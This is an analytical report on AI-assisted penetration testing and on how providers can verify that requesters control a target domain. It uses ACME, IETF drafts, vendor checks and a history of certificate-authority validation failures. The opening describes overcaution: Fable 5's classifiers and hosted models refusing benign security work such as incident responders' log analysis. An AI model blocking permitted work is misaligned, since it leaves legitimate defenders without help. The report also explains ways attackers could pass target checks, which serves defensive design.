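Some requests in the low-risk category are blocked because of what Anthropic calls a safety margin. The classifiers let through only requests that look very clearly safe, so they block some harmless ones in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models. Even requests in the benign category can be refused, as happened when hosted models turned away Hugging Face's responders, who were analysing logs and investigating a break-in.

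Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities that other widely available models could also find, but not those that only top experts would normally spot. This boundary will move as other companies' models improve, and users who ask for a review of their own code can't know in advance which kind of vulnerability it contains. Fable 5 could therefore refuse to help undisputed owners of the code for reasons unrelated to their right to examine it.

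### What a claim or a check is worth

Evidence helps a provider only if honest and malicious users differ in how often they can produce it. In an invented example, 950 honest people and 50 malicious ones ask an AI system for a penetration test.

| Evidence | Honest users who show it | Malicious users who show it | Malicious share of those who show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| Claims permission | 855 (90%) | 45 (90%) | 5% |
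| Asks to delete logs | 19 (2%) | 20 (40%) | 51% |
| Passes a target check | 760 (80%) | 1 (2%) | 0.13% |

A claim of permission doesn't help identify malicious users here, because both groups make it equally often. Of the 900 people who claim permission, 5% are malicious, the same share as among all requesters. A target check is far more informative, because only one of the 761 people who pass it is malicious.

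The ratio of malicious to honest users among those who pass a check equals the starting ratio multiplied by the malicious pass rate divided by the honest pass rate. The starting ratio is 1 to 19. The target check passes 2% of malicious users and 80% of honest users, which cuts the ratio to one fortieth of that, or 1 to 760. Relying on the claim passes 90% of both groups, so the ratio stays at 1 to 19.

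A claim of permission could even make it more likely that the user is malicious. If 5% of users were malicious, and 90% of them claimed permission but only 60% of honest users did, 7.3% of the claimants would be malicious. The 2024 models that refused more often when students mentioned permission behaved as if malicious users were more likely to claim it.

The request to delete logs is evidence from content. It raises the malicious share from 5% to about half, which is a good reason to refuse or ask questions. But most of the malicious users in the example never make such a request, and they look much like everyone else.

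The drawback of the target check is that 190 honest users fail it, almost four times the 49 malicious users who do. A provider would therefore be wrong to treat failure as a sign of bad intent. The clinic's testing firm would be one of the 190 unless the contractor agreed to place its token.

The 2% pass rate also depends on the system limiting its help to the target that the user verified. Anyone can register a domain for a few dollars and place a token on it, so if passing for one domain unlocked help with every other, nearly all the malicious users could pass. Even with the limit, some attackers might get through by taking over the target first. If 20% of the malicious users passed instead of 2%, they would make up 1.3% of those who passed. That is still well below the original 5%, but ten attackers would get help instead of one.

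The true share of malicious users is unknown. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but that count excludes attackers it missed, and calculating the share would also require the total number of people who asked for security help. Whether a check is worthwhile depends heavily on this share. If only one requester in 1,000 were malicious, the same check would shut out about 200 honest users and stop at most one attacker for every 1,000 requesters.

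Even that could be a worthwhile tradeoff. Linder and colleagues note that a small fraction of cyberattacks causes a disproportionate share of the damage, while the benefits to defenders add up across many users. Stopping one capable attacker might justify delaying 200 security tests, but it might achieve very little if the attacker could do the same work with an open-weight model.

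## How a domain control check works

That example used an invented figure of 2% for the share of malicious users who pass the target check. The real share depends on what the check requires. For websites, the established method is domain control validation, which certificate authorities (CAs) run before issuing the certificates that browsers use to confirm which site they have reached.

### The internet's directory

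When a patient types clinic.example, the browser first looks up the name in the Domain Name System (DNS), a public directory that lists the numeric address of the server behind each name. Its entries, called records, can also hold plain text (a TXT record) or make one name an alias for another (a CNAME record). Anyone can read a domain's records, but changing them usually requires a login with the DNS provider, the company that publishes them.

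Let's Encrypt's *Challenge Types*, a guide from a non-profit CA, explains that the DNS provider may be a different company from the registrar that sold the domain. A third company may host the web server, so the clinic could have three accounts for one website, with a different person knowing each password. The checks described here test access to the DNS records or the web server, but not to the registrar account through which the clinic holds the domain.

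### A token for one account

The standard check is part of ACME, a protocol that lets software obtain and renew certificates automatically. *Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME)* (Barnes et al., 2019) describes how the check works. When an account requests a certificate for clinic.example, the CA replies with a token that must contain at least 128 bits of randomness, the equivalent of 128 coin tosses.

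The check depends on the string appearing on the domain after the CA creates it. It can't depend on secrecy, because the token becomes public as soon as the applicant publishes it. An attacker could undermine the check by requesting tokens until the CA happened to issue a string that was already in the clinic's records. With 128 random bits, that would take about 10²² years at a billion requests per second.

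The token must also work for only one account. Barnes et al. describe an attacker who sits between the clinic and the CA. The attacker uses their own account to request a certificate for the clinic's domain, then forwards the CA's token to the clinic, which publishes it because it is expecting one. The CA finds the token and accepts it as proof that the attacker's account controls the domain.

ACME prevents this by giving every account a secret private key, which signs its requests, and a matching public key. The applicant then has to publish more than the bare token:

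published string = token + "." + fingerprint of the account's public key

The fingerprint is a short code that software computes from the key. The clinic's software adds the clinic's fingerprint, but the CA expects the attacker's, so the strings don't match and the check fails.

An AI provider with a secure connection to its users could record which account received which token. Neither method protects a clinic whose staff publish a stranger's token because they think it is for something else. *Domain Control Validation using DNS* (Sahib, Huque and colleagues, 2026), the IETF's draft on such checks, describes a dishonest service that gives its customers a record meant for a different service. The draft recommends putting the provider's name in the record's name, so that whoever adds it can see which service it is for. For security testing, it would be sensible to mention the testing too.

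### A DNS record or a file on the server

ACME has two main methods. In the HTTP challenge, the applicant puts the string in a file in a fixed folder on the web server. The CA looks up the server's address in the DNS, downloads the file and compares its contents with the expected string. In the DNS challenge, the applicant's software computes a fingerprint of the whole string and publishes it as a TXT record at `_acme-challenge.clinic.example`, where the CA looks for it. Let's Encrypt says applicants often have to wait as long as an hour for a new record to reach all of a DNS provider's servers.

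Both methods rely on answers that cross networks the CA doesn't control. Someone who can forge DNS answers can make a record appear to exist, or send the CA to the wrong server for the file. An attacker can often interfere with traffic in only one region, so Barnes et al. recommend that the CA check from several points on the internet, and attacks on CAs have shown the need for this precaution.

The file shows that the applicant can write to one folder on the server that the domain name points to. Barnes et al. warn that if a server lets ordinary users write to this folder, any of them can pass the check. Some websites redirect all requests for unknown pages to another domain, and whoever runs that domain may be able to pass too.

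The TXT record shows that the applicant can edit the domain's DNS records, which usually gives more control than being able to write files on its server. Someone who can edit the address record can send visitors, including the CA, to their own server and pass the file check there, whereas write access to the server alone doesn't allow changes to the DNS. Let's Encrypt has long required the DNS challenge for wildcard certificates, which cover every name directly under a domain.

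For security testing, a verification file has the advantage of sitting on the server the AI system will attack, as long as the domain name still points there when the test begins. A TXT record shows only control of the name, which its holder can point at someone else's server. A provider that wants evidence about both the name and the server has to check both.

### How long a pass lasts

In ACME, the CA records each passed check with an expiry date, and the applicant should delete the file or record once the check is over. According to *A Survey of Domain Control Validation Techniques using DNS* (Sahib, Huque and colleagues, 2026), Let's Encrypt's certificates last 90 days, after which the site needs to pass the check again with a new token.

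Frank (2026) explains in *DNS-PERSIST-01*, a post on Let's Encrypt's blog, that each new token gives fresh proof of control. But renewal software must be able to edit the DNS each time, so copies of the DNS credentials end up in many places where an attacker might find them.

In Let's Encrypt's alternative, the domain's manager publishes a standing TXT record that names the CA and one account. That account can then renew certificates without further DNS changes. By default, the record covers one exact name and never expires, but the manager can extend it to subdomains or add an end date. The CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers agree on rules for certificates, approved the method unanimously in October 2025. Frank gave the second quarter of 2026 as the target for full release. The IETF specification, *ACME Persistent DNS Challenge* (2026), was still a draft in May.

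A standing DNS record would suit a company that tests its site every week. It could also contain more information than a random token. A record that listed one account, one domain and an end date would be close to written permission, although that permission would come from whoever edits the DNS.

The danger of a standing record, as Frank notes for certificates, is that protecting the account's key becomes the central concern. Attackers already use stolen API keys to reach AI models. If the clinic's account had a standing record, a thief with its key could get help attacking the clinic's site. Requiring a fresh token for every test would stop the thief, unless the thief could also edit the clinic's DNS.

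Sahib and colleagues describe a compromise that would also help outside testers. The clinic publishes a CNAME record that redirects the provider's token lookup to a name on the testing firm's domain. The firm would need help from the clinic's contractor only once, because it can then publish a fresh token for every test without access to the clinic's DNS. The clinic can end the arrangement by deleting the CNAME record.

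### Draft rules for everyone else

ACME is for certificates, and other services that check domains, from Google Workspace to GitHub, have devised their own DNS checks. Sahib and colleagues are drafting common rules for these checks. According to the IETF's history of the draft, a working group adopted it in July 2022 and held a last call for comments in February 2023, but was still revising it three years later. Version 13 came out in June 2026 and expires on 24 December unless another version replaces it. The IETF lists the draft as needing a revision and waiting for the group's chairs to approve the next step. Nobody is currently required to follow it. If it is approved, it should become a Best Current Practice, the IETF's label for recommended procedures.

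Earlier versions of the draft required 128 bits of randomness in each token, as ACME does. In February, co-author Erik Nygren (2026) announced that the draft now gives less specific guidance instead. The current text requires each token to be unique enough to guarantee that it appeared in the DNS because the provider issued it.

Sahib and colleagues want providers to make clear whether a record covers a single name, all names directly beneath it, or the whole domain. They find that no existing DNS check for general services makes this distinction in the record itself. In a large organisation, the person who sets up a service may have no authority over the rest of the domain, and the colleague who adds the record can't tell how much of the domain it will cover. Sahib and colleagues suggest using a different record name for each scope.

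They also want providers to state how long a token is valid and, if the record must stay in place, how often they recheck it. Sahib and colleagues report in their survey that tokens typically expire within a few days, and GitHub's after seven. That is the deadline for using the token, and customers can't tell from it how long a successful check will count.

A record that stays in the DNS becomes weaker evidence over time. Sahib and colleagues explain that a remaining record shows only that nobody has removed it, or that a new owner of the domain has copied it back. They therefore accept long-lasting records only when the provider ties them to a specific account. Even then, deleting the record has no effect until the provider next checks for it.

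Domains also change owners, and a provider that links stored data to the domain instead of the account could give the new owner the old owner's data. In a security testing product, that data might include a list of unfixed vulnerabilities.

### AWS Security Agent

AWS (2026) made its AI penetration testing generally available on 31 March, and by August it was part of AWS Continuum. It covers applications in AWS's own cloud, in competitors' clouds and on companies' own premises. Its agent tests web applications autonomously. AWS (2026) charges by the task-hour and offers preset limits such as 20 or 30 hours. A mistake in the domain check could therefore lead to many hours of attacks on someone else's site.

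Customers enter a domain or subdomain and choose from three methods, which AWS describes in its guide.

With the DNS method, the customer publishes a TXT record that AWS generates. If the domain is registered in the same AWS account through Route 53, AWS's DNS service, one click creates the record and completes the check. Anyone with sufficient access to that account can then pass the check without a separate DNS password.

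With the HTTP method, the customer puts a token in a file at a fixed address on the web server, and AWS downloads it over HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP. ACME requires unencrypted HTTP for its file check because, on many shared servers, an encrypted request can reach another customer's site by default. AWS tells customers whose domains are on the public internet to have a valid certificate first. If AWS rejects certificates for the wrong name, it should not accept a file from another customer's site.

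The third method is for private networks in AWS's cloud and uses no token. AWS checks that the domain resolves to a private address and that its name exactly matches the target of the test. Anyone can point a domain they control at a private address, so passing this check is weak evidence of who controls the server. The customer's ability to connect the agent to the network is presumably better evidence. Since February, AWS (2026) has also let a central security team test networks that other accounts in the same organisation share with it. Sharing a network is a deliberate act, so it may be better evidence of consent than a token.

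The first two methods automatically cover all subdomains. This is fairly reasonable for the DNS method, because whoever edits a domain's records can usually create and redirect its subdomains. It is harder to defend for the HTTP method, and Let's Encrypt doesn't issue wildcard certificates based on HTTP validation. A file on the clinic's main web server would let the agent test billing.clinic.example, which may run on a different server with different administrators.

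In the guide, AWS considers permission as well as control only when customers who can't pass ask for manual verification.

AWS's *verify_target_domain*, which documents the command that starts a check, lists the possible results as pending, verified, failed and unreachable. The command returns the time of verification but no expiry date, and the guide doesn't mention repeat checks. AWS may still run them, but customers can't tell from these documents how long a pass stays valid.

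### Snyk, Pensar and Strix

Three other companies with automated security testing products describe similar checks.

| Product | Accepted proof | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | A TXT record or a file; for private networks, a private address | Someone who can edit the DNS, write to the web server or connect the private network |
| Snyk | A TXT or CNAME record, a file, or a tag in the website's HTML code | The same people, except for private networks, and possibly someone who can only edit web pages |
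| Pensar | A TXT record, or a file for users who can't edit the DNS | Someone who can edit the DNS or write to the web server |
| Strix | A TXT record, which Strix can create itself | Someone with write access to the company's Strix account, once an administrator has connected the DNS provider |

Pensar's *Verifying Domains* departs furthest from the IETF draft. The token for a domain never changes, and Pensar advises customers to leave the record in place permanently, which it says poses no security risk. Pensar is right that a stranger can't do much with a copied token, since it works for only one domain and starting a test requires access to the customer's Pensar workspace. But if a second check finds the old record, that shows only that nobody removed it, so a former employee who still had access to the workspace could verify the domain again without changing its DNS records. Like Snyk,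 Pensar treats a pass as evidence of authorization.

Strix's *Verify a domain through a connected DNS provider* describes a check in which an administrator connects the company's Cloudflare or Vercel account, and Strix can then create the TXT record through it. The person or program that later requests the check doesn't need the DNS password. Strix stores the result as a yes or no, with no field for an end date. A pass shows that an administrator once gave Strix access to the company's DNS, but that administrator may not know about the particular test.

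### What a pass proves

Passing the check with a fresh token proves that someone using the account could change the record or file, either themselves or by persuading someone else, between the time the provider issued the token and the time it checked. Sahib and colleagues call this "direct or delegated" access in their survey. The proof assumes that the provider saw the real record or file, not a forgery.

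Suppose the clinic's web developer leaves in March and nobody changes the DNS password. In June, the developer opens an account with an AI provider, receives a token and publishes it in the clinic's DNS records. The check passes, correctly, because the developer can still edit those records. Repeating it every week wouldn't help. If the clinic changes the password, the developer can't publish a fresh token. But a standing record that the developer created before leaving would keep working until someone deleted it and the provider checked again.

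An intruder who has broken into the clinic's web server can write a file there and pass the HTTP check, as Barnes et al. acknowledge for certificates. The DNS check would normally stop the intruder unless the server also stored the DNS credentials, which is why Let's Encrypt warns against keeping full DNS credentials on a web server. Passing the check helps the intruder mainly with reaching systems they haven't yet broken into. Under AWS's rule, these would include subdomains on other servers. A provider could limit the damage by accepting a file as proof only for the exact domain name where it found the file.

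A marketing agency may manage the clinic's DNS to set up newsletters and campaign pages. The agency could then pass the DNS check for the whole domain, including the patient portal, which nobody hired it to test. Barnes et al. write that an owner who outsources the DNS has no defence against tampering by the company that runs it, because outsiders treat the records that company publishes as genuine. The clinic could instead keep control of the DNS and, as Sahib and colleagues suggest for such cases, let the agency add records only under a specific prefix.

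In the last case, patients pay their bills at pay.clinic.example, a name the clinic controls, on a server that a payments company runs. If the clinic published a TXT record for clinic.example, AWS's automatic cover would extend to the payments server, even though the payments company had not taken part. Sahib and colleagues caution that the hierarchy of domain names doesn't necessarily match ownership and administrative control. A provider could catch this by requiring a file on pay.clinic.example itself, which the clinic couldn't place without the payments company's help.

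## How domain checks have failed for certificate authorities

Certificate authorities (CAs) have made the same mistake about who controls what, along with several others. Their failures are unusually well documented because browser makers expect a CA to explain each one in public. Browser makers track CAs in a shared register, the Common CA Database, whose incident rules require a CA to answer questions within a week.

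### What a wrongly issued certificate allows

When a browser connects to clinic.example, the server presents a certificate, and the browser checks that a trusted certificate authority signed it. Anyone else with a certificate for clinic.example could run a copy of the booking site that browsers would accept as genuine, and read whatever patients typed into it.

An attacker can exploit a false certificate only under two further conditions, according to *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), internet infrastructure company Cloudflare's account of a case that affected its own service. The victims' devices must trust the CA that issued the certificate, and the attacker must intercept the traffic between the victims and the real server. CAs check domain control to stop attackers earlier, when they try to get the certificate.

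Any trusted certificate authority (CA) can issue a certificate for any domain, so every site depends on every trusted CA's domain check. Even if a clinic picks a careful CA for its site, an attacker can apply to a careless one for a certificate for the same domain.

### Trusting the wrong contact

For years, many CAs accepted a response to an email in place of a token. The CA looked up the domain in WHOIS, an old public directory of who registered each domain, and emailed a link to the contact address listed there. If someone clicked the link, the CA took that as proof of control.

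Each domain ending has its own WHOIS server. The .mobi server had moved to a new address some years earlier, and the old address expired in December 2023. In August 2024, researchers at the security company watchTowr bought the old address for $20 and started a WHOIS server there. watchTowr Labs' *We Spent $20 To Achieve RCE And Accidentally Became The Admins* (2024) reports 2.5 million queries from more than 135,000 systems within days. Some came from CAs. GlobalSign, a large CA, offered to send the verification email to a watchTowr address when the researchers tried to request a certificate for microsoft.mobi.

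GlobalSign heard about this from a journalist on 9 September. According to its incident report, *GlobalSign* (Bonjean, 2024), the company maintained its own list of WHOIS servers and had no process for keeping it matched to the official one. It stopped issuing .mobi certificates within five hours and found none that it had issued wrongly. But its list was also out of date for other domain endings, so it could no longer rely on the checks behind 264 certificates in 14 endings, and it revoked them all by 13 September.

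For some of those certificates, GlobalSign had reused an earlier WHOIS check for the same customer and domain, as the rules allowed, so one bad lookup could support several certificates.

GlobalSign first corrected the list, then stopped using automated WHOIS lookups. It had concluded that even the official list was unreliable because its publisher can't make registries keep their entries current. An AI provider that looked up a domain's registrant to confirm ownership could run into the same problem. ICANN (2025) has since warned that rogue WHOIS servers can return false information about who registered a domain.

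SSL.com, another CA, emailed the right address but then verified the wrong domain. It let applicants publish a contact address in their domain's DNS records, and a reply from that address was supposed to verify the domain whose records listed it. SecurityWeek's *SSL.com Scrambles to Patch Certificate Issuance Vulnerability* describes how a researcher used an aliyun.com address as the contact for a test domain in April 2025. SSL.com then marked aliyun.com, the website of Alibaba's cloud business, as verified and issued the researcher a certificate for it.

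SSL.com disabled the method, revoked that certificate and found ten more with the same fault, dating back to June 2024. Some of the ten may have gone to people who managed the sites, but SSL.com had no valid proof that they did. A receptionist with an email address at clinic.example would have passed the same check.

### Taking part of a domain for the whole

The Chinese CA WoSign made a similar error with subdomains. In June 2015, Stephen Schrauger applied for a certificate for med.ucf.edu, a University of Central Florida subdomain that he could verify. He also asked for www.ucf.edu by mistake, and WoSign approved it. To confirm the problem, he used his GitHub user page, schrauger.github.io, to obtain a certificate for github.com.

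Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues*, a record kept by the maker of the Firefox browser, attributes WoSign's errors to two bugs. In one, a WoSign engineer misread a rule allowing a CA that had verified example.com to add www.example.com without another check. The engineer applied the rule in reverse, so control of any subdomain was enough to get a certificate for the whole domain. The other bug, which was worse, let applicants who had passed a check for one domain add any other domain to the order. Mozilla concludes that the second bug, not the first, produced the GitHub certificates.

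WoSign counted 33 wrongly issued certificates, 21 from the misread rule and 12 from the other bug. Its staff noticed the GitHub certificates the next day, because "github" was on a list of names to check more closely, and revoked them. They treated the case as a curiosity and didn't look for others. WoSign fixed the bugs two months later, in an unrelated update, and the university's certificate was still valid almost a year after that. WoSign's auditors missed the problem.

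GitHub's security team reported the unauthorized certificate to Google in August 2016. After an investigation, Google (2016) announced that Chrome would stop trusting WoSign and StartCom, a CA that WoSign had bought without telling Mozilla. Apple and Mozilla made similar decisions. The failed domain checks were only part of the reason. WoSign had also backdated certificates to get around a browser deadline.

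Inferring control of a domain from control of one of its subdomains is dangerous because hosting services give subdomains to strangers. An AI provider that repeated WoSign's mistake would let anyone with a free GitHub page use its AI to attack GitHub. Inferring control of subdomains from control of the domain above them, as AWS does, is safer, despite the problem with pay.clinic.example.

### Sharing a server with strangers

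In January 2018, Frans Rosén of the security firm Detectify found that TLS-SNI-01, one of Let's Encrypt's domain checks, relied on a false assumption about web hosting. Let's Encrypt connected to the server behind a domain and asked for a made-up site name derived from a token. The applicant passed if the server answered with a certificate for that name, which the applicant was supposed to have installed.

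The TLS-SNI-01 check assumed that only the people who ran a domain could decide how its server answered. Let's Encrypt's *2018.01.09 Issue with TLS-SNI-01 and Shared Hosting Infrastructure* (2018) explains that at least two large hosting companies put many customers on one address and let any of them upload certificates for any name, so one customer could pass the check for another customer's domain. The domain's owner had done nothing wrong, and neither the owner nor Let's Encrypt could easily see that the host allowed this.

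Let's Encrypt switched off the TLS-SNI method the day it received the report. At first it planned to list the vulnerable hosts, block them and restore the method for everyone else. Two days later, it announced that there were too many such hosts and that it would retire the method (*2018.01.11 Update Regarding ACME TLS-SNI and Shared Hosting Infrastructure*, 2018). Accounts could still use it for a while to renew certificates they already held. Much of the burden fell on the many legitimate sites that had to switch to another check.

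A file check on the clinic's shared platform likewise relies on the platform to keep customers out of one another's folders, and an AI provider would have to assume that hosts it has never examined do the same. Let's Encrypt's experience suggests that a list of hosts that don't would soon be out of date.

### Trusting the route

CAs also assumed that a message sent to a domain's server would reach it. Traffic between networks follows routes that they announce to one another through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). An attacker who controls a network can falsely announce a route to someone else's addresses, and traffic for those addresses may then go to the attacker's network instead. If a CA's request takes the false route, the attacker can answer with the right token.

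Birge-Lee, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Bamboozling Certificate Authorities with BGP*, were the first to show on the real internet that attackers can use BGP to obtain false certificates. They obtained them from leading CAs in controlled tests designed to be ethical. They also studied 1.8 million certificates and concluded that an attacker could obtain a false one for the vast majority of domains.

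They proposed that CAs repeat each check from several points on the internet, as Barnes et al. recommend for ACME. They also proposed that CAs watch for suspicious route changes and delay certificates when they see one. Within days, Hollebeek (2018), an employee of the CA DigiCert, recommended the paper to other CAs in a message titled *BGP attacks on Validation*.

Let's Encrypt was among those that adopted the first proposal. *Experiences Deploying Multi-Vantage-Point Domain Validation at Let's Encrypt* (Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues) describes the tradeoff. The checking points must be different enough that one false route is unlikely to fool them all, but each extra point adds delay and work. Even with several points, an attacker might find a route that misleads enough of them, or redirect traffic for the domain's DNS servers instead of its website. *How Effective is Multiple-Vantage-Point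 Domain Control Validation?* (Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee and colleagues, 2023) therefore counts attacks on DNS servers when measuring the protection.

### Intercepting traffic at the host

Checking a domain from several places doesn't help if every route leads through the interceptor. That appears to have happened to jabber.ru, the largest Russian service for XMPP, an open messaging system. Its servers were hosted in Germany by Hetzner and Linode. In October 2023, its administrator received a warning about an expired certificate but found none on the servers. Someone was intercepting connections before they reached the servers, using a separate certificate that they had forgotten to renew.

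The Record's *Alleged covert wiretap on Russian messaging service blown by expired TLS certificate* reports that the interception may have lasted six months, and that investigators confirmed 90 days of it. The interceptor could read messages, change them and send new ones from users' accounts. The investigators suspect that German authorities ordered the hosting companies to set it up, but neither the companies nor the government had confirmed this when the article appeared.

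A CA that checked jabber.ru from several locations would have received a correct answer each time from what looked like the correct server. *Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident* suggests a different fix. A domain's owner can publish a DNS record that allows only one account at one CA to obtain certificates. The interceptor would then have needed that account's private key as well as control of the traffic. The owner also needs DNSSEC, which uses signatures to reveal forged DNS records, or the interceptor could fake this one. Even then, a government might be able to compel the DNS company, the registrar or the CA to cooperate.

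This repair is useful to an AI provider because it lets the owner set a limit in advance. The clinic could publish a DNS record that names the accounts allowed to request tests of its site, or that rules out AI testing altogether. An intruder who could write a file on the web server would then fail the check unless they could also change the DNS. The record would work only with providers that agreed to look for it.

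### When the checker fails

Someone who controls a CA's own systems does not need to deceive its domain check. In June 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch CA that issued certificates for government services as well as websites. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the security firm Fox-IT's report on its investigation for the Dutch government, found that the intruder reached all eight servers that managed certificates. The first false certificate dates from 10 July.

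DigiNotar detected the break-in on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about and believed it had contained the damage, but it had missed one that covered Google's subdomains. For weeks, someone used that certificate to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, almost all of them in Iran, and may have captured their Google passwords. DigiNotar had still not revoked the certificate when it appeared in public on 28 August.

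Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified at least 531 false certificates but couldn't determine how many more there were. The intruder had tampered with DigiNotar's logs, which were stored on the compromised servers, so a clean log couldn't show that a server had issued no false certificates. Everyone therefore had to stop trusting all the certificates from those servers. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticizes DigiNotar, which went bankrupt after the attack, for not reporting it promptly to customers or the authorities.

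The Croatian CA Fina failed without any intruder, and the failure did much less harm. Between February 2024 and August 2025, it issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that looks up domain names for millions of devices. Fina told Cloudflare that these were internal tests and that somebody had entered the wrong address. It hadn't properly checked who controlled the address, and most of the other names on the certificates weren't registered to anyone.

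Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple's devices didn't trust Fina by default, but Microsoft did, as the public *Incident Report* that alerted Cloudflare pointed out. Fina revoked some of the certificates within minutes, but one stayed valid from May to September 2025.

People discovered the certificates because Fina had entered them in Certificate Transparency logs, public lists where anyone can search for certificates issued for their own domains. Engineers developed the logs in response to the DigiNotar attack. The logs don't prevent false certificates, and someone has to check them to find any. Cloudflare helps run the system and sells customers alerts based on it, yet missed the entries for 18 months. Its software didn't send alerts for numeric addresses, and it had left alerts off for some of its own names because there were too many to review. It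 also misjudged two outside reports before it acted on a third.

### The repairs by December 2026

Researchers, an applicant and members of the public exposed most of these failures. In the two cases where someone intercepted real users' traffic, the attacker had broken into the CA or had a network position directly in front of the victim's server. That is mildly encouraging for checks based on tokens, although an attacker who has found a way to fool them has good reason to hide it. The cases also don't provide a real pass rate for malicious users to replace the invented 2%, because nobody knows how many people tried and failed.

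The CA/Browser Forum has responded mostly by giving CAs fewer choices. Its *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026) contain a closed list of permitted checks. In early 2015, WoSign made another mistake by letting applicants choose which port, or numbered channel on the server, it would use for the check. Ordinary users of a shared computer can usually open the high-numbered ports, and a researcher obtained a certificate for a university this way. Mozilla found that WoSign hadn't broken the letter of the rules, which then accepted any agreed change to a web page on the domain. The Forum has since restricted the ports and file locations that CAs may use.

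CAs must now check a domain from several locations, and since September 2025 they have had to refuse a certificate if too few remote locations confirm the result. The minimum number of remote locations rose to four in June 2026 and will rise to five on 15 December. DigiCert uses several locations for all the common validation methods, including the standing DNS record method that Let's Encrypt has adopted.

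The Forum is also retiring weak checks. It banned the use of WHOIS contacts from 15 July 2025, and it proposed a ballot to phase out the remaining methods that use email or phone calls (CA/Browser Forum, 2025). The ballot took effect on 12 January 2026 (Zacharopoulos, 2026, *Results of Review Period*). Together with two related ballots, it removes 11 methods, according to the Chrome Root Program's *HTTPS certificate industry phasing out less secure domain validation methods*. The last of these methods end in March 2028, so some email checks are still allowed, including the type that SSL.com got wrong.

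Certificate authorities can also fail to retire a banned method completely. DigiCert disclosed that it had continued to rely on some old WHOIS checks after the ban because its software failed to block those it had reached through a DNS alias. The company found the error in a review it had planned to catch such failures.

Finally, the Forum is reducing how long a certificate lasts and how long a CA may reuse a domain check for new certificates.

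| Certificates issued from | Longest certificate life | Longest reuse of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

In 2026, a domain can change owners in January, and the previous owner can still use an old domain check to get a new certificate in June. That certificate might remain valid into the following year.

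Browser makers, not the Forum, enforce public logging. Many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with proof that it appears in at least two logs. Most other programs, including many that look up domain names or carry messages, don't require this proof, so an attacker could use an unlogged certificate against them without alerting the domain's owner.

### What an AI provider would have to do without

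An AI provider can copy the technical fixes fairly easily. It can check for a token from several network locations, accept only a few well-understood methods and repeat the check before every test. A provider that downloads the token over HTTPS and rejects invalid certificates also benefits from the CAs' precautions, because someone who diverted its traffic would also need a false certificate. But it would also be exposed to the CAs' mistakes.

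The institutions around CAs are much harder to copy.

| Safeguard | For a CA | For an AI target check |
|---|---|---|
| Common rules | The Forum's requirements, which browsers enforce | The IETF's draft, which nobody has to follow |
| Outside audit | Every year, against those rules | No shared standard to audit against |
| Public record | Certificate logs | No common log of passed checks |
| Expulsion | Browsers can stop trusting the CA | Nobody stands between the provider and the target |
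| Recall | The CA can revoke the certificate | The provider can stop a test but can't take back its findings |

Of these, audits have the weakest record. WoSign's auditors missed its worst errors, and WoSign defended the auditors by arguing that few would have found such a technical problem. Mozilla blamed WoSign as well as the auditors, because a CA must tell its auditors about failures. An annual audit might still catch an AI provider that never tested its check or kept no records.

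When a checking method fails, a certificate authority needs records that show which certificates relied on it. GlobalSign took days to find the 264 affected certificates, partly because its staff had to write new database searches. WoSign couldn't guarantee a complete list of the certificates it had issued after checks on unusual ports, because it hadn't recorded the port. An AI provider should be able to find every test that relied on a given method, host or account, and should store these records where someone who breaks into the checking system can't alter them.

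A public log would help the clinic discover that a stranger had passed a check for its domain. Attackers could also use it to see who was testing which systems, and perhaps which companies expected to find problems. Some organisations already avoid certificate logs to keep the names of their servers private. A provider could instead send a private notice to the domain's registrant and wait a day before testing. The notice might go to an out-of-date contact, as in the .mobi case, but that mistake would be less serious because the notice would grant no permission. Cloudflare's experience suggests that such notices must be rare enough for people to read them.

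AI providers face no close equivalent to the threat of expulsion. A CA depends on browser makers, who can make its certificates nearly worthless by ceasing to trust them, as they did with WoSign's. An AI provider both runs the check and relies on the result. The clinic never chose the provider and can't withdraw trust from it. If the provider's agents always connected from published addresses, websites could at least block them. A legislator or insurer could also demand proper checks, but neither would see every test, whereas a browser checks every certificate it is shown.

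A certificate authority's (CA's) mistake can affect anyone whose device trusts it, and an attacker can pick the weakest of many CAs. An AI provider has an advantage over a CA because a mistake in its check affects only what its own system will do. Attackers could still pick the weakest provider, so one company's strict check would protect the clinic only from attacks that use that company's system.

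### Whether a mistake can be undone

If a CA learns that it can't rely on a domain check, the rules require it to revoke the certificate within 24 hours, which can be disruptive. In 2024, DigiCert took five days to revoke 83,267 certificates after an error in its domain checks. BTW Media's *DigiCert's revocation deadline turned certificate validation into an uptime accountability test* reports that the company delayed after discussing the impact with browser makers and others. Chrome's representatives, commenting on DigiCert's report, wrote that they had not demanded any particular course of action and would not punish DigiCert for the delay alone.

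CAs also revoke certificates when no one is in danger. In April 2026, SSL.com revoked a large batch because of a breach of the Forum's rules. SSL.com's *Compliance Update* (2026) stresses that no domain check had failed.

Revocation only limits future harm. It couldn't undo the theft of passwords from Google's users in Iran. Its protection is also uneven, because revocation information takes time to reach devices. When Fina's certificates were discovered, Microsoft used its own faster mechanism to block them before Fina had revoked them all.

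An AI provider can act faster while its own agent is running the test, because no browser has to receive an update. It can immediately stop the agent, close the account and refuse further help. But it can't take back a description of a flaw in clinic.example that the agent has already given the user, an exploit that the user has downloaded, or patients' records that the agent retrieved to confirm the flaw. A description of a flaw may be useful to an attacker immediately, whereas a false certificate is useless until the attacker can intercept traffic.

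The best time to catch a mistake is therefore before the provider releases the results. The provider could repeat the ownership check at the end of a test, notify the domain's owner and withhold details of serious flaws until the owner has had time to object. This would delay honest customers, who may want to start repairs the same day, so a provider might reserve these steps for new accounts or domains that have recently changed owners.

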